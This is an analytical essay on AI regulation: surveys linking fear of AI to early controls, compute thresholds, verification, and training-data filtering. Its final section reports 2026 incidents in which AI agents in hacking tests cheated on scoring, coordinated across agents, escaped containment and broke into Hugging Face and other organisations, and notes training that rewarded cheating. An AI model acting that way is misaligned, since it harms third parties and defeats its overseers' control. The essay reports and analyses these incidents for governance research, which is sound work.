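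A company's lobbying can be a better guide than its essays to what regulation it will accept. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the November essay, but he notes that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted by then was its own October draft, which is much weaker than the essay's proposals and would override certain state laws. He predicts that Anthropic will oppose a strong version of Amodei's plan, but says he will change his mind if the company supports such a bill in the new Congress.

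An author's preferred policy can also influence how they describe the danger. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models while warning about them. A campaigner who wants to stop AI for any reason may put extinction first because it is the strongest argument for a ban. In both cases, the danger described would match the stage at which the author wants regulation, as expected, even though the policy preference came first.

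Self-selection can also make views of the danger seem more closely tied to particular policies than they are, because people who fear catastrophe but are undecided about policy have little to propose. Suppose that 100 people expect catastrophe and only 40 of them want a halt. If 20 of those 40 publish a proposal but only 6 of the other 60 do, a reader will find that 20 of the 26 proposals, or 77%, call for a halt, although only 40% of the group wants one.

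## Whether surveys and votes link fear of AI to early control

Surveys can also reach people who have never published a proposal. To test Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim, researchers would have to ask the same people how dangerous they think AI is and at which stage they want to control it. No survey discussed here does this fully. The closest one found that Americans who are worried about AI are much more likely to support limits on development, but it had no questions about deployment.

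### Worried Americans and bans on development

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The sample resembled the population in age, gender, education, income, race and region. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Perceived risk was each respondent's average rating of four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

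The researchers then measured support for two kinds of policy, both of which act on development. The first was slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The second was a set of bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentient AI.

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both the bans and slowing down. When perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale), predicted support was 0.59 standard deviations higher for the bans (about 1 point) and 0.49 higher for slowing down (about 0.8 points). These estimates account for age, gender, income, education, race, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation in support for bans it explained from 20%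 to 46%.

People who trusted the government more also gave both policies somewhat more support, but the effect of trust (0.12 for bans and 0.16 for slowing down) was much smaller than that of perceived risk. The measure of trust included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it partly reflects whether people think control can work.

The survey may overstate the link between perceived risk and support for bans. Agreeing with its statements raised both scores, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both. This tendency was probably mild. The average was 4.90 for supporting regulation that slows AI down and 3.40 for opposing it, which adds up to 8.3, and perfectly consistent respondents would produce a total of 8. Some support for banning sentient AI may also come from concern for the AI.

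A greater problem is that the measure of perceived risk combines extinction with much smaller harms and leaves out how soon they might happen. The average for extinction was 3.86, slightly toward disagreement, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations. The result therefore concerns general worry about AI more than the "imminent or existential danger" in the claim.

The lack of a question about deployment matters most, because worried people may simply want more regulation of every kind. In this invented example, fear could affect support in either of two ways:

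| Group | Support limits on training | Support tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly worried | 30% | 50% |
| Very worried, if fear increases support for all rules | 70% | 90% |
| Very worried, if fear shifts support towards earlier rules | 70% | 55% |

Support for limits on training rises from 30% to 70% in both cases, so Bullock and colleagues would have found the same strong link. The first pattern would still fit Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument about defence in depth, but it would mean that fear has more effect on how much regulation people want than on the stage at which they want it.

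### AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. He asked when "we should build AGI", which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Those who took the risk more seriously tended to want AGI later.

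Unusually, Field asked about timing and severity separately. Of his respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He did not estimate the effect of either belief while holding the other constant, so his results don't show whether timing or severity matters more.

The link may also arise partly because people in the same community learn their views on risk and timing together. AI safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, rejected both statements much more firmly than academics or people in industry did, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". Most had also come through a single fellowship programme.

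Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Turning an AI off is a late safeguard, and trusting it can make early control seem unnecessary. But people who want AGI later do not necessarily want a law to delay it.

A much larger survey found less agreement about pace than its estimates of danger might suggest. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024, the group invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues. It analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year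 earlier.

When the survey asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found similar disagreement about pace in the previous round.

Across several versions of the question about danger, 51% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If the same people answered the question about pace, at least 17% of them (51% minus the 34% who preferred slower progress) saw that much danger but did not prefer slower progress. That share is higher if some of those who preferred slower progress saw less danger. Fear may still make people more likely to want a slowdown, but checking this would require a breakdown of the answers on pace by perceived risk. The sample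 probably also includes too few researchers from the leading companies, and the answers predate the incidents of 2026.

In a newer and much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. That figure probably comes from the same survey and includes those who wanted a complete stop. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people could be wrong by about ten percentage points.

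Of the Cybernews respondents, 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That question combines the danger's timing and severity. Most respondents also thought the main dangers came from how people might use AI and from the effects of its spread on society, which is a reason to regulate use or spread.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts rate the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged 24 risks over the following five years. As a group, they thought that if everyone carried on as usual, 18 of the risks would each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", they thought only five would. They gave developers and governance bodies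 the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, but developers could act during training or at release, so this does not show whether the experts wanted early control.

### Polls of the public

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

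Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. The preference was weakest in China and India, and in China it could have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that worried people accept less innovation in return for safety, but a government can put safety first at any stage. The proposals did not mention stages, and they concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so respondents probably thought about how AI is used.

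Most polls do not link fear of AI to policy. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025. In that poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would advance beyond human control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People may see both great danger and real benefits in AI, and both matter when assessing the claim that fear of AI is linked to support for early control.

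After the elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, said that four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slowed development. He added that 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He did not name the polls he was citing, so these figures are weaker evidence than results from a survey with a known sample and wording.

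Even if the figures are right, they don't show support for limits on training. People may accept slower development as a side effect of tests before release, and "too quickly" may refer to AI at work or in schools. If four in five want safety rules and 53% think AI will probably destroy humanity, at least a quarter of Americans want the rules without expecting that outcome, so fear of extinction can't be the only reason for their support.

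### Data centres on the ballot

In the November elections, voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. It cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Wiblin thinks AI was only about the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the Republicans. The poll and Wiblin may both be right, since a voter can call several issues major factors.

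Local restrictions on data centres resemble early control because developers need data centres to train frontier models. They may also limit deployment, since data centres run finished models for customers. A company that cannot build in one county may build in the next, so a local restriction may change where training happens without reducing it.

Voters may also have had different motives. Someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction could give the same answer to a pollster who asks about "AI and data centres" together. Crowell & Moring expects Congress to respond to public hostility with bills on data centres' environmental and energy effects. Existing bills would make data centres disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, or pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need. If lawmakers have understood voters correctly, local costs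 explain much of the opposition, but the bills are only indirect evidence of what voters think.

The two motives can also occur together. William Lawrence, the newly elected representative who called for a pause on AI development, campaigned mainly against local data centres. His supporters may have agreed with him about both, or only about the data centres.

A pollster could separate the motives by asking about a data centre in a distant state. People worried about water, noise or local power prices would object to it much less than to a nearby one, while people who wanted to stop the training of dangerous models would oppose both. Until pollsters ask questions like this, the measures are poor evidence that fear of AI leads to early control.

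### Does fear come first?

Even a strong link between fear and support for early control would not show whether either causes the other. Distrust of technology companies could produce both. Someone might also join a campaign against AI because of their job and then adopt its warnings about extinction. Bullock and colleagues accounted for trust in companies, which makes distrust a less likely explanation, but they say their data cannot establish causation.

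To find out, researchers would have to change people's view of the danger and then see whether their preferred policy changed too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came close to the first step. At a Harvard event in March 2026, 89 people gave their views before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and a discussion of his arguments. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

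These people had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the study had no comparison group. Its only question close to policy was whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, but people could agree with that whether they favoured controls on development, proliferation or deployment. Field gave his respondents one of four texts at random, including a news article that did not mention existential risk, and found no clear difference in their effects. People may therefore change their minds in some settings and hardly at all in others.

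Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention. Otherwise, people who expect strict regulation may report a low risk because they expect regulation to reduce it. If those people also support early control, the survey would understate the link between that support and fear of AI.

### A survey that could test the claim

A better survey would measure each judgement about risk separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters who rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms. The survey also asked whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI progress, but that question does not distinguish training from release. Researchers would also need to ask about the timing and reversibility of each harm and the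 stage at which it would arise.

They could then adapt Lundgren and Tallberg's method and include the stage among the features of each proposal. One question might be:

"Which law would you prefer? Under the first, companies need government permission to train the most powerful AI models. Under the second, they may train any model but must pass a government safety test before releasing it. Assume that both laws cost the same and that officials can enforce them equally well."

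Other pairs would include a ban on publishing model weights and rules on particular uses. The assumption about enforcement keeps doubts about evasion from affecting the answers. Half the respondents could first read evidence that the danger is near, and the other half evidence that it is distant. If the first half chose the limit on training more often, this would support the claim about imminence. A second experiment could test severity in the same way. If worried people chose the limit on training more often only when they expected harm during training, the stage at which the harm arises would explain their choice better than the size of the danger.

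## What can be measured and controlled at each stage

How well a rule works depends heavily on the stage at which it applies, although people answering the survey question above had to assume that officials can enforce a limit on training and a test before release equally well. Officials can find a very large training run fairly easily, but the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. They can regulate a model closely while its developer hosts it, but hardly at all after the developer publishes the weights.

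### Finding a large training run

Computing power is easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI because it is physical. Sastry and colleagues, whom Kembery quotes, call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning officials can find it, keep it from particular buyers and count it. Large increases in training compute would also be hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Kembery cites an estimate that a hundredfold increase would take about as much power as the Hoover Dam supplies.

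The supply of chips is also easy to monitor while so few companies make them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, which Barnett wants them to keep. He considers tracking new chips much easier than finding those already sold, although most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

Inspectors could account for nearly all of the world's AI chips and still miss enough to train a frontier model. If there were 10 million chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the remaining 200,000 would be more than enough by Barnett's estimate.

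Developers are learning to train a single model across many small sites (distributed training), and both frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on how to do it. This makes the missing chips more of a concern, because their owner may not have to bring them together in one place. Barnett suggests that regulators could limit the memory of any cluster they do not monitor, or start to monitor smaller clusters. Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic that distributed training produces, though a competent developer might disguise it.

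### How quickly a compute threshold wears out

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less training compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* in *t* years:

| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
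| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 20× | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a law meant to cover every model with this ability would therefore have to lower its threshold to about a ninth of its present level within two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to about a thirty-sixth.

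Researchers disagree widely about the true rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single scale of capability, *C*. They assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA series, since models of one generation share a training method and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

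e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The answer is very sensitive to *k*. The LLaMA 2 models on their own imply an improvement of 4× a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models imply 20×.

Other researchers have used different evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates progress from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving its author's own view, reviews published estimates, which range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model.

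| Source | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study | 2× to 6× |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6×, with a range of 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200× |

The estimates vary so much partly because companies often do not disclose their training compute, and because models soon reach the top score on any one test. The Epoch AI author adds that one of his own papers assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time. He says this is clearly false and may have inflated the paper's result by a factor of up to nine. He also distrusts fitted lines like MIRI's, because each may be based on only a few models and some have produced absurd rates such as 30,000× a year.

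MIRI's estimate may be too high, but it is the most relevant one for setting a threshold because it measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how soon a developer with less compute can match what a leader has already done, and includes gains from post-training. The older estimates mostly cover pre-training. A regulator could reasonably plan for an improvement of 3× to 10× a year and review the threshold annually.

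Thresholds may last longer if most of the gains require large amounts of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The switch saved more compute in larger training runs, about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16, according to the Epoch AI author's description of the experiments. If the pattern continues, a developer who stays far below the threshold benefits less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of 10^26.

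According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, if a leading model takes 10^26 FLOP today, its successor in two years might take 2.5 × 10^27. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would still cover that successor, but would miss new models that match today's leader with less compute. A compute threshold is therefore a fairly good trigger for rules about new and untested abilities, but a poor way to contain existing ones. Lowering it would help contain existing abilities, but it would also bring in many more developers, so early control would lose the advantage of having only a few to supervise.

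A developer can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do this, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and spending more compute on running the model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A law can deal with some of this by counting the compute behind every model that went into the new one, but a developer who starts from somebody else's model may not know how much compute it took.

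### Running a model for longer

The fourth method is the hardest to fit into a training threshold. A developer or user can let a model reason at greater length, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 10% of attempts, and an automatic test shows at once whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is

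1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

A user who generates fifty answers and keeps the best one uses fifty times as much compute to run the model, but the model's training compute is unchanged. This method depends on being able to recognise a good answer quickly. A programmer can test fifty pieces of code in minutes, but a chemist may need weeks to test a single recipe, so extra attempts probably increase the danger from hacking more than the danger from chemical or biological weapons.

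*Beyond Training* finds that every threshold regime it covers imposes duties once training compute reaches a set amount, and that none sets a threshold for the compute used to run the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining the two amounts into one score, a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would get the same score if its user used ten times as much compute to run it.

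Training compute is fixed when training ends, but users choose how much compute to use each time they run the model. A company that hosts a model can cap this amount, and a regulator could require the cap. Nobody can cap it for an open-weight model. However, Barnett points out that if a dangerous ability appears only when the model uses an enormous amount of compute to run, users will need a large cluster, which officials may already be monitoring.

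### What rival states could check

A treaty would also require each government to check what its rivals are doing. Barnett assesses the possible checks and is much more hopeful about hardware than about software.

| What a state would need to know | Possible check | How well it might work |
|---|---|---|
| How many new chips a rival receives | Tracking output at a few factories | Fairly well while production stays concentrated |
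| Where a rival keeps its existing chips | Satellite images, power use, sales records | Well for large civilian sites, poorly for smuggled chips and military sites |
| Whether chips are switched off | Inspectors confirm that they have no power | Well, but nobody can use the chips |
| Whether chips are training a banned model | Monitoring devices on or near the chips | Only prototypes and demonstrations so far |
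| Whether a rival has stopped banned research | Interviews with researchers | Poorly for classified programmes |
| Whether a rival has deleted a model | None known | An unsolved problem |

The fourth row is the most important for a limit on training that still lets people use existing models. A monitoring device has to distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing commercial or military secrets, and it has to withstand tampering by a government with plenty of money and physical access to the chips. If the device fails, states could still switch the chips off and let rivals inspect them. This check is the most reliable, but it is also the most expensive, because states would lose the economic benefits of the AI they already have, and it may be the hardest to get a government to accept.

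Deleting a model is difficult because training normally produces many copies, as developers run the model on different chips and save versions along the way. A state could destroy every copy it has and still be unable to prove that it had done so. Barnett concludes that it is far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards, when a few chips may be enough to run it.

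He also finds some hope in the fairly small number of researchers who can advance the frontier, because a government would have trouble recruiting them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. That obstacle would disappear if AI models could do the research themselves. He cites the nuclear START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept them for AI today.

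### Chips, theft and imitation

Export controls on chips leave a rival with less compute, but better methods gradually make up for it. Suppose the controls leave the rival with a fifth of the leader's training compute, while both have equally good methods. The rival can match the leader's current model once the compute needed to train such a model has fallen to a fifth. This takes about 18 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, 11 months at sixfold and 6 months at twentyfold. The delay is longer if the rival's methods are worse, and shorter if it obtains more chips or copies from the leader.

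The Epoch AI post mentions that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. This shows that controls on chips do not guarantee a long lead. They may still have widened the gap, but a single case is not enough to tell by how much.

Barnett worries about both smuggled chips, which leave no formal records, and chips that companies sell legally. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast. He proposes that sellers offer small customers remote access instead of chips, and that new chips work only if their location is verified. Controls on the machines that make chips may stay effective longer than controls on chips, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

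Weights are far easier to move than chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave its servers, a thief would need 100 days to send a terabyte over the internet, though compressing the weights would shorten this.

Distillation does not require the weights. In an early example cited in the Epoch AI piece, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. Both models are tiny by today's standards, so the proportions may not hold for frontier models. A company that hosts a model can look for customers who collect its outputs in bulk. But if about a thousand examples can be enough, as in the research mentioned earlier, a careful imitator may look like any other customer.

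### What a lag of some months buys

These routes all affect how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag at six to twelve months, a figure taken from 2024 research, including a study by Epoch AI. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is less precise, saying that open-weight models may spread the dangerous abilities of frontier models "a few months after their release". Several of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The gap may have narrowed since 2024, although the second figure is a remark in an introduction and not a measurement.

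The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare only once they discover the danger. If open-weight models are eight months behind and testers take two months to find that a closed model can break into a common type of software, the software's makers have six months to fix it before open-weight models can do the same. That is often enough time to update software, but rarely enough to pass a new law or build a vaccine factory. Testing closed models before release would give defenders an earlier start.

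A pause can also shorten the lag between closed and open-weight models. If the leading closed developers stop for six months while open-weight developers carry on, an eight-month lead shrinks to two. The lead shrinks less if the open-weight developers rely on distilling the leaders' models, because a pause leaves them with nothing new to copy. In that case, a limit on frontier training may also slow the spread of new abilities, even without any rule on open weights.

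### Hosted and released models

A company that hosts a model can monitor, filter or withdraw it, suspend a user's account, or change the model overnight. A regulator can order any of these steps and test the next day whether the company has complied. In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the experiment described below, calls the filters fragile because users have found so many ways around them. It adds that they can plausibly work only if people have to use the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

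These powers end once the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The University of Oxford says this problem has worried many governments. A model's good behaviour at release is also weak evidence of how a copy will behave after users remove its safeguards. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the weights from spreading if a developer shares them with only a few partners, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

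For an open-weight model, a release condition is therefore the last rule that can prevent its spread. Testing before release has to cover what the model could do after somebody has altered it, which is harder than testing the unaltered model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists such testing as an unsolved problem, along with releasing a model in stages and monitoring its use afterwards.

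### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers could act earlier and try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in an experiment first published in August 2025. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers), on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One model learned from the full collection. For the others, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology.

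The strongest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. A weaker version used a second model to check some of the flagged documents and put back those that seemed harmless. This checking took less than 1% as much compute as training. The researchers measured the result with questions about related but harmless biology, to avoid handling dangerous information.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of this test that required them to complete a statement without seeing a list of answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning. The models also resisted the researchers' attempts to teach them the missing biology, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated text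 did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards used for comparison.

In this experiment, then, acting during development achieved something that later safeguards did not. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had originally read, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not much. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 worth of computing for someone who already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the greater obstacle, because the harmless research data and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their makers over $200,000, and dangerous data might be harder to assemble. The filter may therefore stop an amateur but not a government laboratory.

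Filtering also fails if the model can look the information up. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well. Adding a later safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of the forbidden topic largely solved this problem. No combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. Two layers that each stop a different attack may therefore both fail when someone combines the attacks, as with the correlated failures discussed earlier.

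The experiment covered only small models that could not hold a conversation, and the researchers tested them with short questions on one area of biology. A model's score on such questions is not enough to establish whether it could help somebody carry out an attack.

Work in 2026 has extended the result in some ways and weakened it in others. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which gives a better tradeoff between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. It also finds that filtering works better on larger models, which is encouraging because regulators worry about models much larger than those in these experiments.

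Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models trained on proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. However, further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 in computing even for the largest.

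Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge in a model while training it on filtered data. For a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering itself explains the resistance in the original experiment, and argue that removing information does not guarantee that a model will be hard to retrain.

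Requiring filtering would regulate development without limiting how large a model a company could train. Such a rule might deprive honest biologists of a useful tool. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible remedy, a training method that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then publish a version without that part and keep the full one for trusted users, but somebody could still steal the full version.

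Filtering is less useful to people who mainly fear that AI will escape human control. O'Brien and colleagues found that it can remove precise knowledge, such as facts about a pathogen, but does not reliably prevent harmful tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with dangerous requests. A model's tendency to deceive its developers or resist shutdown may not come from any identifiable set of documents, so developers would not know what to remove.

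## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into another company's computers during a test, although nobody had asked them to. This was the best-documented AI accident of the year, and removing dangerous documents from the training data would probably not have prevented it. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their work. These events offer evidence about the stage at which harm arises and what developers achieve by pausing.

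### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that some tasks may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. Many looked for ways to cheat instead, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

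OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused. Most already had the code but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

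Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. On 19 July other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert on 19 July about OpenAI's own systems led the company to connect them to the attack the next day.

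OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent gain internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue, according to OpenAI. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

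The harm arose during testing. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so conditions on release would not have applied to it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Testing can therefore cause harm even after a model is released.

Training probably contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. One agent received a high reward after copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data without permission. OpenAI concludes only that this may have made the later behaviour more likely. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose but, according to The Decoder, wants independent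 researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused it and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

### Other tests and a training run

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026) attributes the incidents to internet access left available through a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. In September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes further unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during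 security tests.

The clearest case during training occurred on 20 September, when a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that an agent used this access to reach an outside chatbot. No serious damage is known, so this was more a loss of containment than a harmful attack, but it happened before any rule on release could have applied.

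California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, also mentions Australian government websites. Reports of the suit do not establish whether the agents involved were in training, under test or in ordinary use, so the case cannot yet count as evidence for controls at any particular stage.

### Harm after release

People have also misused released models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had got into a few of them. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it was able to notice the suspicious use, close the accounts and warn the victims, but for some of them the response came too late.

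In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of companies. According to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, Anthropic was within days investigating a report that outsiders had gained access through a supplier. If the report is right, even this very limited release led to some proliferation, though of access to the model, not of its weights.

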